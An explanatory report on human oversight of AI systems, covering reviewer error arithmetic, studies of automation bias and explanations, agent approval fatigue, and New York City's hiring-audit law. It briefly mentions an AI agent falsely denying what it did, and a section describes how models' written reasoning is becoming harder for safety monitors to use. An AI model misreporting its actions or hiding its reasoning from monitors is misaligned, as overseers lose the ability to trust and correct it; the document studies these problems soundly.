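Suppose software pays a company's suppliers and gets 98% of payments right. Each wrong payment loses the company €5,000, and each correct payment that is held up costs it €50 in late fees. Out of 1,000 payments, a human reviewer stops ten of the 20 wrong ones, which saves €50,000, and delays 49 of the 980 correct ones, which costs €2,450. The share of payments handled correctly falls from 98% to 94.1%, but the company is €47,550 better off before paying the reviewer.

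Human review can also improve accuracy but increase total harm, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose 90% of a bank's fraud alerts are genuine, and cancelling a genuine alert does twice as much harm as leaving a false one in place. If a reviewer checks 1,000 alerts and cancels 50 false ones and 45 genuine ones, there are five fewer errors overall, but cancelling the genuine alerts does as much harm as leaving 90 false ones in place.

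The AI Act has a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers each independently catch half of the wrong matches, they catch 75% between them. But if each also rejects 5% of the right matches, the share of right matches lost rises from 5% to almost 10%. That loss is worth accepting if a wrong match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. However, the rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a wrong match in these areas can do great harm.

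### An experiment with HR and banking staff

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. They began by having 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. For the hiring half of the study, the applicants added sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending half, they received money that was tripled and chose how much to return to the lender.

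The researchers trained models on these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality to predict an applicant's performance, and favoured men strongly and Germans more weakly. The "fair" models used neither. In summer 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, a generic model or neither. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

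| Advice | Professionals | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | 474 | Bias against men disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic model | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, so their review did not remove its discrimination. But they didn't follow either model very closely. Even when two applicants' overall grades differed by two levels, the professionals picked the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation, and as a group they earned no more with a model than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

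The researchers had warned the professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed it at least as much as the fair model. Although the warning was about the model's bias rather than automation bias, the result is discouraging for any provider that hopes to satisfy Article 14 with a notice.

The experiment gave the professionals little reason to resist, because it paid them for performance and not for fairness. They also never met an applicant or faced a discrimination claim. Real recruiters might take more care, although the follow-up interviews give some reason for doubt. The 13 volunteers interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well and when to override the software. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding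 the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers clear guidelines on overriding, along with data about their own performance and possible biases.

### Reviews of the wider evidence

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies can make governments' use of faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing the algorithms, because officials can point to the person in charge. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This is a demanding test, but an agency could begin by measuring *c* and *f* in a pilot.

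*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, has the largest body of measurements, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The effect is small, and because the comparison is with the better of the two, a doctor with an AI tool may still do better than a doctor without one. Combinations lost accuracy when the AI was better than the person and gained accuracy when the person was better.

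The meta-analysis found the losses in tasks where people made decisions, and significantly better results in tasks where they created content. The better results are encouraging for people who draft letters with a chatbot, but checking a finished AI-written letter is closer to making a decision. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about today's models.

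Adding a person may also make the public trust a system more than it should. According to In-Mind, a growing number of studies show that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human takes part. They may assume the human can explain or change the output. If DocBot's diagnoses are no more accurate after a doctor approves them, the doctor's approval reassures patients without making them safer.

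### Child-welfare staff who noticed wrong scores

Human reviewers sometimes catch the system's errors. *A case for humans-in-the-loop*, published in 2020 by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examined real decisions at an American child-welfare hotline. Staff decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, using software that scored the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault gave some cases the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

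Unlike the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the hotline staff were making decisions in their own field and had information beyond the score, including what the caller had told them. They could therefore judge a case without depending entirely on the software. The study does not show that they would have caught a subtler fault, such as a small bias against one group of families, which might never make any single score look odd.

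A university could create similar conditions when it uses AI to mark essays. An instructor who taught the student can often tell when a mark is surprising, but a temporary marker who sees only the essay and the AI's score is closer to the position of the professionals in the experiment.

### Reviewing what generative systems write

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in computer science and psychology to check marks that a language model had given to students' answers. The specialists had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for borderline marks or for the kinds of answer the model was likely to misjudge.

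These were workshops on designing better software, so they give no reliable values for *c* or *f*. But the time limit resembles conditions at work, where organisations often buy AI to save time and then leave little time for checking. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking all 82 answers takes two hours and 44 minutes. A reviewer with 20 minutes can check ten properly or glance at all of them.

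Faas and a different group of researchers later followed a real oversight job for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. If every student had one conversation a week, the eight tutors would together have to review about a quarter of the conversations.

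The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. For most of the course it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first. The researchers used it to update the assistant only once. The logs left out students' names to protect their privacy, so a tutor who found a wrong explanation of a statistical test could report it but had no direct way to tell the student who had read it.

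The researchers then changed the tutors' software. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and tutors liked a feature for sharing examples with one another. But they remained unsure whether their corrections mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot fix this unless reviewers' corrections reach the system and the people it affects. The study has no comparison group and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, but the conclusion is convincing because the interface did not determine whether corrections reached the system or those people.

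### Rare errors and lost skill

Reviewers find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer checks 50 a day, an error comes up about every 20 working days. Until then, skipping a check causes no problem. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, describes classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had an error rate of around 55%, either missing problems that the automation had missed or following its faulty prompts, even though the information they needed was available to check.

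Reviewing a system's work can also weaken the skills that review depends on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, but they still have to step in when something difficult goes wrong. In the World Economic Forum's example, a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-written contracts may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. A junior lawyer who has never drafted a contract may not learn to notice such omissions.

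*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence that long use of automated systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The evidence varies in quality. The paper cites initial findings that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity, but this doesn't show that a reviewer will miss more errors. Its argument that people need practice to keep these abilities is stronger because it doesn't rely on brain scans. For example, a student who never does statistics without an assistant will have trouble telling when the assistant has chosen the wrong test.

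### Overseeing agents

AI agents make review harder because their users have to judge a series of actions, often while the agents are still working. If an agent takes one action every two seconds and a person needs ten seconds to judge each, then after a minute the agent has taken 30 actions and the person has judged six. If the agent waits for approval before each action, it works at the person's speed and loses much of its advantage.

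Users often approve requests without reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They also describe interviews with experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault. An agent's own report can't replace checking either, as the false denial by OpenAI's agent showed.

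Careless approval may also affect later models, because developers can train them on users' feedback. People who keep approving poor actions could teach future agents that those actions are acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues raise this possibility in a position paper, which reports no new experiment and does not estimate how often approval fatigue leads to harm.

Organisations can reduce how many decisions users have to make. An HR agent could read the leave calendar and draft replies freely, but ask before it sends a message or changes anybody's pay. Engineers could block access to other files. If the agent asks for approval five times a day instead of 200, its user has a realistic chance of reading each request. This works best for actions with clear boundaries. A harmless-looking draft can still contain a wrong figure that the user later sends.

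### Remedies for weak review

Reviewers are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. An obvious remedy is to hide the answer until they have made a judgment. In the DocBot example, suppose each case has two possible diagnoses, and the doctor and DocBot make mistakes independently. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 cases.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
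|---|---|---|
| DocBot right | 720 | 180 |
| DocBot wrong | 80 | 20 |

The doctor and DocBot disagree in 260 cases, which include 80 of DocBot's 100 errors. DocBot is right in the other 180, so the doctor shouldn't simply overrule it. But if the hospital sends all 260 to a senior doctor who gets 90% of them right, overall accuracy rises to 95.4%. The gain shrinks if the doctor and DocBot tend to make the same mistakes. The doctor also has to diagnose every patient unaided, which uses up most of the time DocBot saves. The method therefore suits serious decisions or a random sample better than routine letters.

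A company can plant known errors in its reviewers' work to show them rare faults more often and measure how many they catch. Airport security systems do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If a company planted 40 errors over several months and its reviewers caught 20, its estimate of *c* would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%. The company should also include outputs it knows are right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 40 errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the software must remove them before they reach a customer or a student.

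Limiting each reviewer's workload is simple but expensive. If a proper check takes three minutes, a reviewer can do 120 in six hours, and a company with 1,000 outputs a day would need more than eight reviewers to check them all. Most companies would do better to check fewer outputs carefully, choosing those where an error would do the most harm. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Rotation gives reviewers a rest, but it may also move them off a system whose weaknesses they have learned.

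The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system to preserve skill, as pilots do when they fly without autopilot. A law firm could have each associate draft one contract a month unaided and compare it with the AI's version. The comparison would also show whether the associate or the AI made more mistakes. The firm would have to count the practice as part of the job, or associates with deadlines would skip it.

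Software can help reviewers by showing the relevant source document beside each answer or letting them sort cases by risk. Explanations are less certain to help. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI's recommendations came with a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics, but the professionals who saw them made no more money than those without AI.

These remedies depend on the reviewer having the authority to refuse. Someone who needs three signatures to reject an output, or who gets a warning for working slowly, will approve more than they should, and may also take the blame when an error gets through. EU data protection law gives companies another reason to give reviewers real authority, because it restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier point to a ruling on the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA, in which the EU's highest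 court looked at how decisions were made in practice. A lender's decision that rests decisively on an automated score can legally count as automated, even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise.

A company can check its own records for signs that reviewers are missing errors. If its system is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer has approved 1,000 outputs without changes, about 20 errors have probably gone through. A manager should then find out how long the reviewer spends on each output and what happens to colleagues who reject outputs.

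## Whether explanations help people control a system

Reviewers might catch more errors if they knew why a system had produced each output. If a bank's software refuses a loan because it misread the applicant's income, a loan officer who can see the mistake can correct it. But people use the word "explanation" for four different things, and not all of them are faithful to what actually caused the output, though an unfaithful explanation can still be very convincing.

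| Kind of explanation | Example for a refused loan | Is it faithful? | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | The whole rule: refuse if debts exceed half of income | Yes, because the software follows that rule and nothing else | Anyone who can follow the rule |
| Input scores | Debt counted for 60% of the result, income for 30%, age for 10% | Roughly, and sometimes not at all | Analysts, and staff who know the method's limits |
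| A reason the model writes | A paragraph about the applicant's debts | Nobody can be sure | Anyone can read it, but few can tell whether it is true |
| Research on the model's internals | Evidence that an internal pattern linked to debt affected the answer | Often for the part studied, but not for the whole answer | Specialists with access to the weights |

Input scores often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. The software changes the loan application slightly many times, for example by raising the income or removing a debt, and records how the original model's answer changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results and uses the formula's weights as the scores. The scores therefore describe the simpler model, which may not work the way the original does.

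A chatbot writes its explanations as it writes the rest of its text, by choosing likely tokens. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an explanation is an argument that the answer is correct, and may not describe how the model reached it. Many recent models also write out their working, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. The working can influence the answer, because each new token depends on the ones before it, but the model may also use something it never wrote down. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the working, which puts deployers one step further from what produced the answer.

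Interpretability research looks for the cause of a model's output directly, by studying the model's internals. For example, researchers record the intermediate numbers a model calculates while it summarizes a contract, and search for a pattern that goes with penalty clauses. They can then suppress the pattern and run the model again. A change in the summary shows that the pattern was part of the cause, and is better evidence than anything the model writes about itself. But each experiment covers a small part of a very large computation, and researchers can misjudge what a pattern stands for. They also need the model's weights, which a company that rents access to ChatGPT or Claude doesn't have.

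### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use readable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, instead of trying to explain black boxes. A black box here is a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

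Rudin's first premise is that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data are structured, meaning they form a table of meaningful facts such as age, income and past arrests. Her main example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, or has more than three past offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar error rates.

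Another premise is that explanations of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and even a close match may give the wrong reason. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal record but ignore race. Both are correlated with race in the American data, so a simple imitation could match the model's predictions well by using race, and would then wrongly give race as the reason for them.

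Rudin adds that an explanation can be accurate and still leave out too much. A common technique highlights the parts of a picture that an image classifier used. In one photo of a dog, it highlighted nearly the same parts as evidence for both "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

The remaining premises concern the people who build and use these systems. Judges have to combine a risk score with facts the model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If each of 130 entries independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73%. Finally, the companies that profit from secret models lose nothing from mistakes, even though a typing error may keep someone in prison for extra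 years.

Rudin concludes that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal, puts the burden of proof on the deployer, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely be allowed. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

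The argument is persuasive for decisions that rest on a table of facts. Its main difficulty is the burden of proof, because a bank can show that a competent team failed to find a readable model, but not that none exists. "Equally accurate" also needs a numerical threshold, since a difference of one percentage point affects 100 people in 10,000. The weaker version avoids both problems and would still make vendors try to build a readable model. A readable model can also be unfair. The Florida rules predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no past offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. But anyone can see this and object to it, which would be much harder with 130 secret factors.

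The first premise fails for open-ended language tasks, because no list of rules or points system comes close to a language model at drafting letters, summarising contracts or tutoring students. Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to structured data, and she accepts that deep learning brought large gains in image recognition.

Organisations can still use a language model without letting it make the decision. In the loan example, the model could read the applicant's payslips and fill in a form with income and debts, and the lender could then apply a published rule to the form. The model might copy a figure wrongly, but a loan officer can check four numbers against the payslips in a minute. An HR department could do the same with notice periods. Essay feedback is harder to divide up this way, so a university that wants a language model to provide it has to accept a model whose workings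 it can't read.

### Why higher trust can mislead

Even a faithful explanation improves control only if it helps people make better decisions. Measuring their trust does not show whether their decisions improve, because an explanation that persuades people to accept every answer also raises their trust in the wrong ones.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people using it. Anything that made people defer to the AI would therefore have looked helpful, even though letting the AI decide alone would have been more accurate still. The 2020 study instead tested 1,626 users on tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good.

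In one experiment, people judged whether beer reviews were positive. People got 82% right alone, and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer with its confidence score got 89%. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI left them at 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The models are now old, but the comparison is still worth copying for buyers. A vendor who claims that explanations help reviewers should show that reviewers do better with them than with a confidence score alone.

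### People who learned that the advice was biased

An article in The Parliament Magazine argues for changes to the AI Act's rules on human oversight. It cites an experiment as evidence that people keep following bad advice from an algorithm after someone explains how it works. The description matches *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), whose results are more interesting than the article's summary suggests.

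The 1,565 participants each guessed the number of dots in 16 images, which contained between 942 and 3,084 dots. They had a minute for each guess, and guessed again after seeing an algorithm's estimate. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas, always at the edges, and scaled up. Its estimates were far too low because the dots were denser in the centre of most of the images. Some participants received an explanation that included a picture of the areas it counted. The table compares the groups with people who received no help.

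| Help | How closely people followed the algorithm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Less closely | No better, possibly worse |
| True number after each round | Less closely | Better |
| Both | Least closely | No significant change |

People who received the explanation relied less on the bad advice, but this didn't help them, because the biased estimate was better on average than their own guesses in 13 of the 16 rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), reported that the explanation made people less accurate. The 2025 version qualifies this finding, since most of the loss of accuracy disappears when the researchers exclude some implausibly low guesses.

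Learning the true number helped, perhaps because people could start from the last true number and judge whether the new image had more dots or fewer, rather than because they learned about the algorithm. Another group received both kinds of help and used an algorithm that worked well on every second image. They followed it more closely on those images, so people can learn when to trust a system if they see how its advice turns out.

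People at work often learn the correct answer late or never. A bank learns within a few years whether its borrowers repay, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Dot-guessing is also very different from professional judgment. For example, a loan officer who learns that the software undercounts part-time income may know how to correct for it.

### Explanations and links from language models

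Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each from a set of 12, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half of the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The first two columns of figures show how often people's final answers were correct. The last two are weighted averages of those figures, on the assumption that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI.

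| Shown with the answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall, if the AI is right 50% of the time | Overall, if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People rated the justification at about 5.5 out of 7 in both cases. Links made people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs, but people with links still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

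The last column shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of explanations. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, explanations raise accuracy by more than nine percentage points, even though people catch fewer of the AI's errors. The gain comes entirely from people deferring to the AI more often. Someone who copied all its answers without reading anything would score 90%, well above every row of the table.

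People opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. Confidence in wrong answers rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 when links were present, so links can reassure even people who never click them. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so reviewers who know the subject better would probably catch more errors.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only a language model's prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's predictions, both right and wrong, and made no significant difference to accuracy, even though participants learned the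 correct answer after every decision.

Palod and colleagues tested whether people could judge a model's answers to questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, half of which the model had got wrong. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%. It was 41.9% with the full reasoning and 40.9% with arguments for and against the answer. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust. Each group had only 25 people, too few to rank the formats reliably. Showing both sides is a reasonable idea, but it needs a larger test.

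### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit from explanations in an experiment using logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the model's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. The model alone got 60%, so those who saw the explanation must have caught some of its errors. The published statistics imply only 80 to 90 participants in total, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

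An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text, which is usually easier than finding the argument from scratch. People with only school physics can't check an explanation of an engineering exam question this way. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half.

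Explanations therefore tend to help when checking them takes less effort than redoing the task. Easy checking doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. In the same LSAT experiment, explanations written by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%. But the pattern fits earlier research cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026), in which people over-relied on AI less when checking was more worthwhile.

A company can estimate whether checking a tool's output is worthwhile. Suppose a tool summarises supplier contracts, and 2% of the summaries contain an error that would cost €500 (the figures are invented). A check that finds 80% of the errors saves an average of €8 per summary (0.02 × 0.8 × €500). If each point in the summary links to its clause in the contract, the check takes five minutes, which costs €3.33 for an employee paid €40 an hour. Without links, the employee has to reread the whole contract, which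 takes 45 minutes and costs €30, while catching every error would save only €10. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the summaries have links.

Links are much less useful for finding omissions. If the summary leaves out a penalty clause, the employee has no link to follow. A checklist of clauses that every summary must mention would catch more of these omissions, but only if the missing clause is on the list.

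### Written reasoning is becoming less reliable

AI developers use automated monitors to check an agent's written reasoning for signs that the agent is about to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a promising opportunity but warned that it was imperfect and might not last.

Monitoring models through their written reasoning now seems to be getting harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what that reasoning contains. Both measures are imperfect, but the researchers concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reached a similar view in December 2026. Its *How AI systems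 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

Interpretability research might eventually provide a substitute for visible reasoning, but AISI finds that other methods cannot yet fully replace it. Developers still have good reason to read a model's visible reasoning, since an admission of wrongdoing there is useful even if the absence of one proves little. Deployers shouldn't treat that reasoning as a record of what happened. If an HR agent writes that it checked the leave calendar, the calendar's access log is better evidence of whether it did.

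### What logs and source links offer

People can learn a lot from a system's behaviour without an explanation of the model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For an HR assistant, the most useful evidence is often the list of documents it retrieved before answering.

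Suppose a company's AI assistant wrongly tells an employee that parental leave needs no notice. If the log shows that the assistant retrieved an old policy, HR can remove it and search for other answers that used it. If the assistant retrieved the current policy and still got the answer wrong, HR can stop it from answering questions about parental leave or show employees the policy instead.

If the log keeps the full prompt, the IT department can also test whether a missing policy document led to the wrong answer. It could send the employee's question to the assistant 200 times with the current policy attached and 200 times without it. If the wrong answer appeared once with the policy and 60 times without it, the missing policy would be a likely cause. This test works only while the vendor still offers the same version of the model.

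Source links let employees do some of the checking themselves. An employee planning leave mainly needs to know whether the leave policy supports the answer, even if a link to it doesn't prove that the model used it. Since most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues didn't open the sources, HR would do better to show the relevant sentence beside the answer. Ordinary software should copy that sentence from the policy so that the model can't reword it.

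## Whether public disclosure and outside audits change behaviour

Source links help employees check individual answers. Supporters of public disclosure want outsiders to examine whole systems, and they expect this scrutiny to make organisations behave better. Several steps must succeed in order for that to happen.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| The organisation publishes information | An employer posts figures suggesting that its hiring software passes over women |
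| Somebody with a stake reads it | A woman who is thinking of applying finds the figures |
| That person can act | She applies elsewhere, complains or sues |
| The organisation feels the cost | It loses good applicants or pays a settlement |
| It changes the system | It adjusts or replaces the software |

If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would work only about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). Researchers can count published documents fairly easily, but those counts cover only the first step, and whether anybody corrects a harmful system depends on the last.

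### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024). It covers tools that score, rank or sort applicants. Most of these tools predict how suitable a candidate is rather than generate text.

An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer must offer one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

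The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the software advances 500 men and 450 women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

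American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can post the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The ratio also depends on who is in the data. Suppose another 300 people applied without stating their gender. The auditor reports how many there were but leaves them out of the calculation. If all 300 were women and the software rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 450 out of 1,300, or about 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, recalculated ratios this way for audits that employers and vendors had posted by early November 2024. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 on the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to one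 group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure was 28%. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

### Why so few employers posted audits

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites in October and November 2023, for up to half an hour each, as a keen job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice for applicants. Students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. None of the audits explained its results well enough to help an applicant decide what to do.

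These figures don't prove that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached another way. Two employers could buy the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and 23 of the 26 that replied to a follow-up email said they weren't. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is hiding a bad result.

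Employers have a good reason to hide bad results. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

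Even the posted audits can give very different impressions, so a vendor and a critic could each quote an accurate figure that suits them. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two findings are compatible because an audit can contain a ratio for every race, both sexes and every combination of the two. If each ratio has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 30 independent ratios has about a 50% chance of containing at least one that low (1 − 0.977<sup>30</sup>).

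Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The city lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little of its own, and one audit used scores from a random-number generator. Employers can also pool data with other companies that use the same software. An applicant usually can't tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that posted it, and in theory none of it has to.

### What the state found when it checked the city

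The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer.

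The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had posted an audit, so they were probably among the employers trying hardest to comply.

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have seen little if most complaints never reached it. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including those to handle complaints better and to use the city's technical experts more. It declined to look for violators without waiting for a complaint, or to find out why so few people complained. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

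Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The changes at the department will make the next two years a fairer test of the law than the first two.

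### Whether hiring changed

The evidence that Local Law 144 changed anyone's behaviour is mostly anecdotal. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes similar caution and employers' concern that traditional recruiting would not reach diverse candidates. In finance, for example, firms have often hired through alumni associations and word of mouth.

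An employer that drops its software may discriminate less or more than before. The audits can't show which, because the law does not require an impact ratio for human recruiters. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which may help if it includes rejected applicants.

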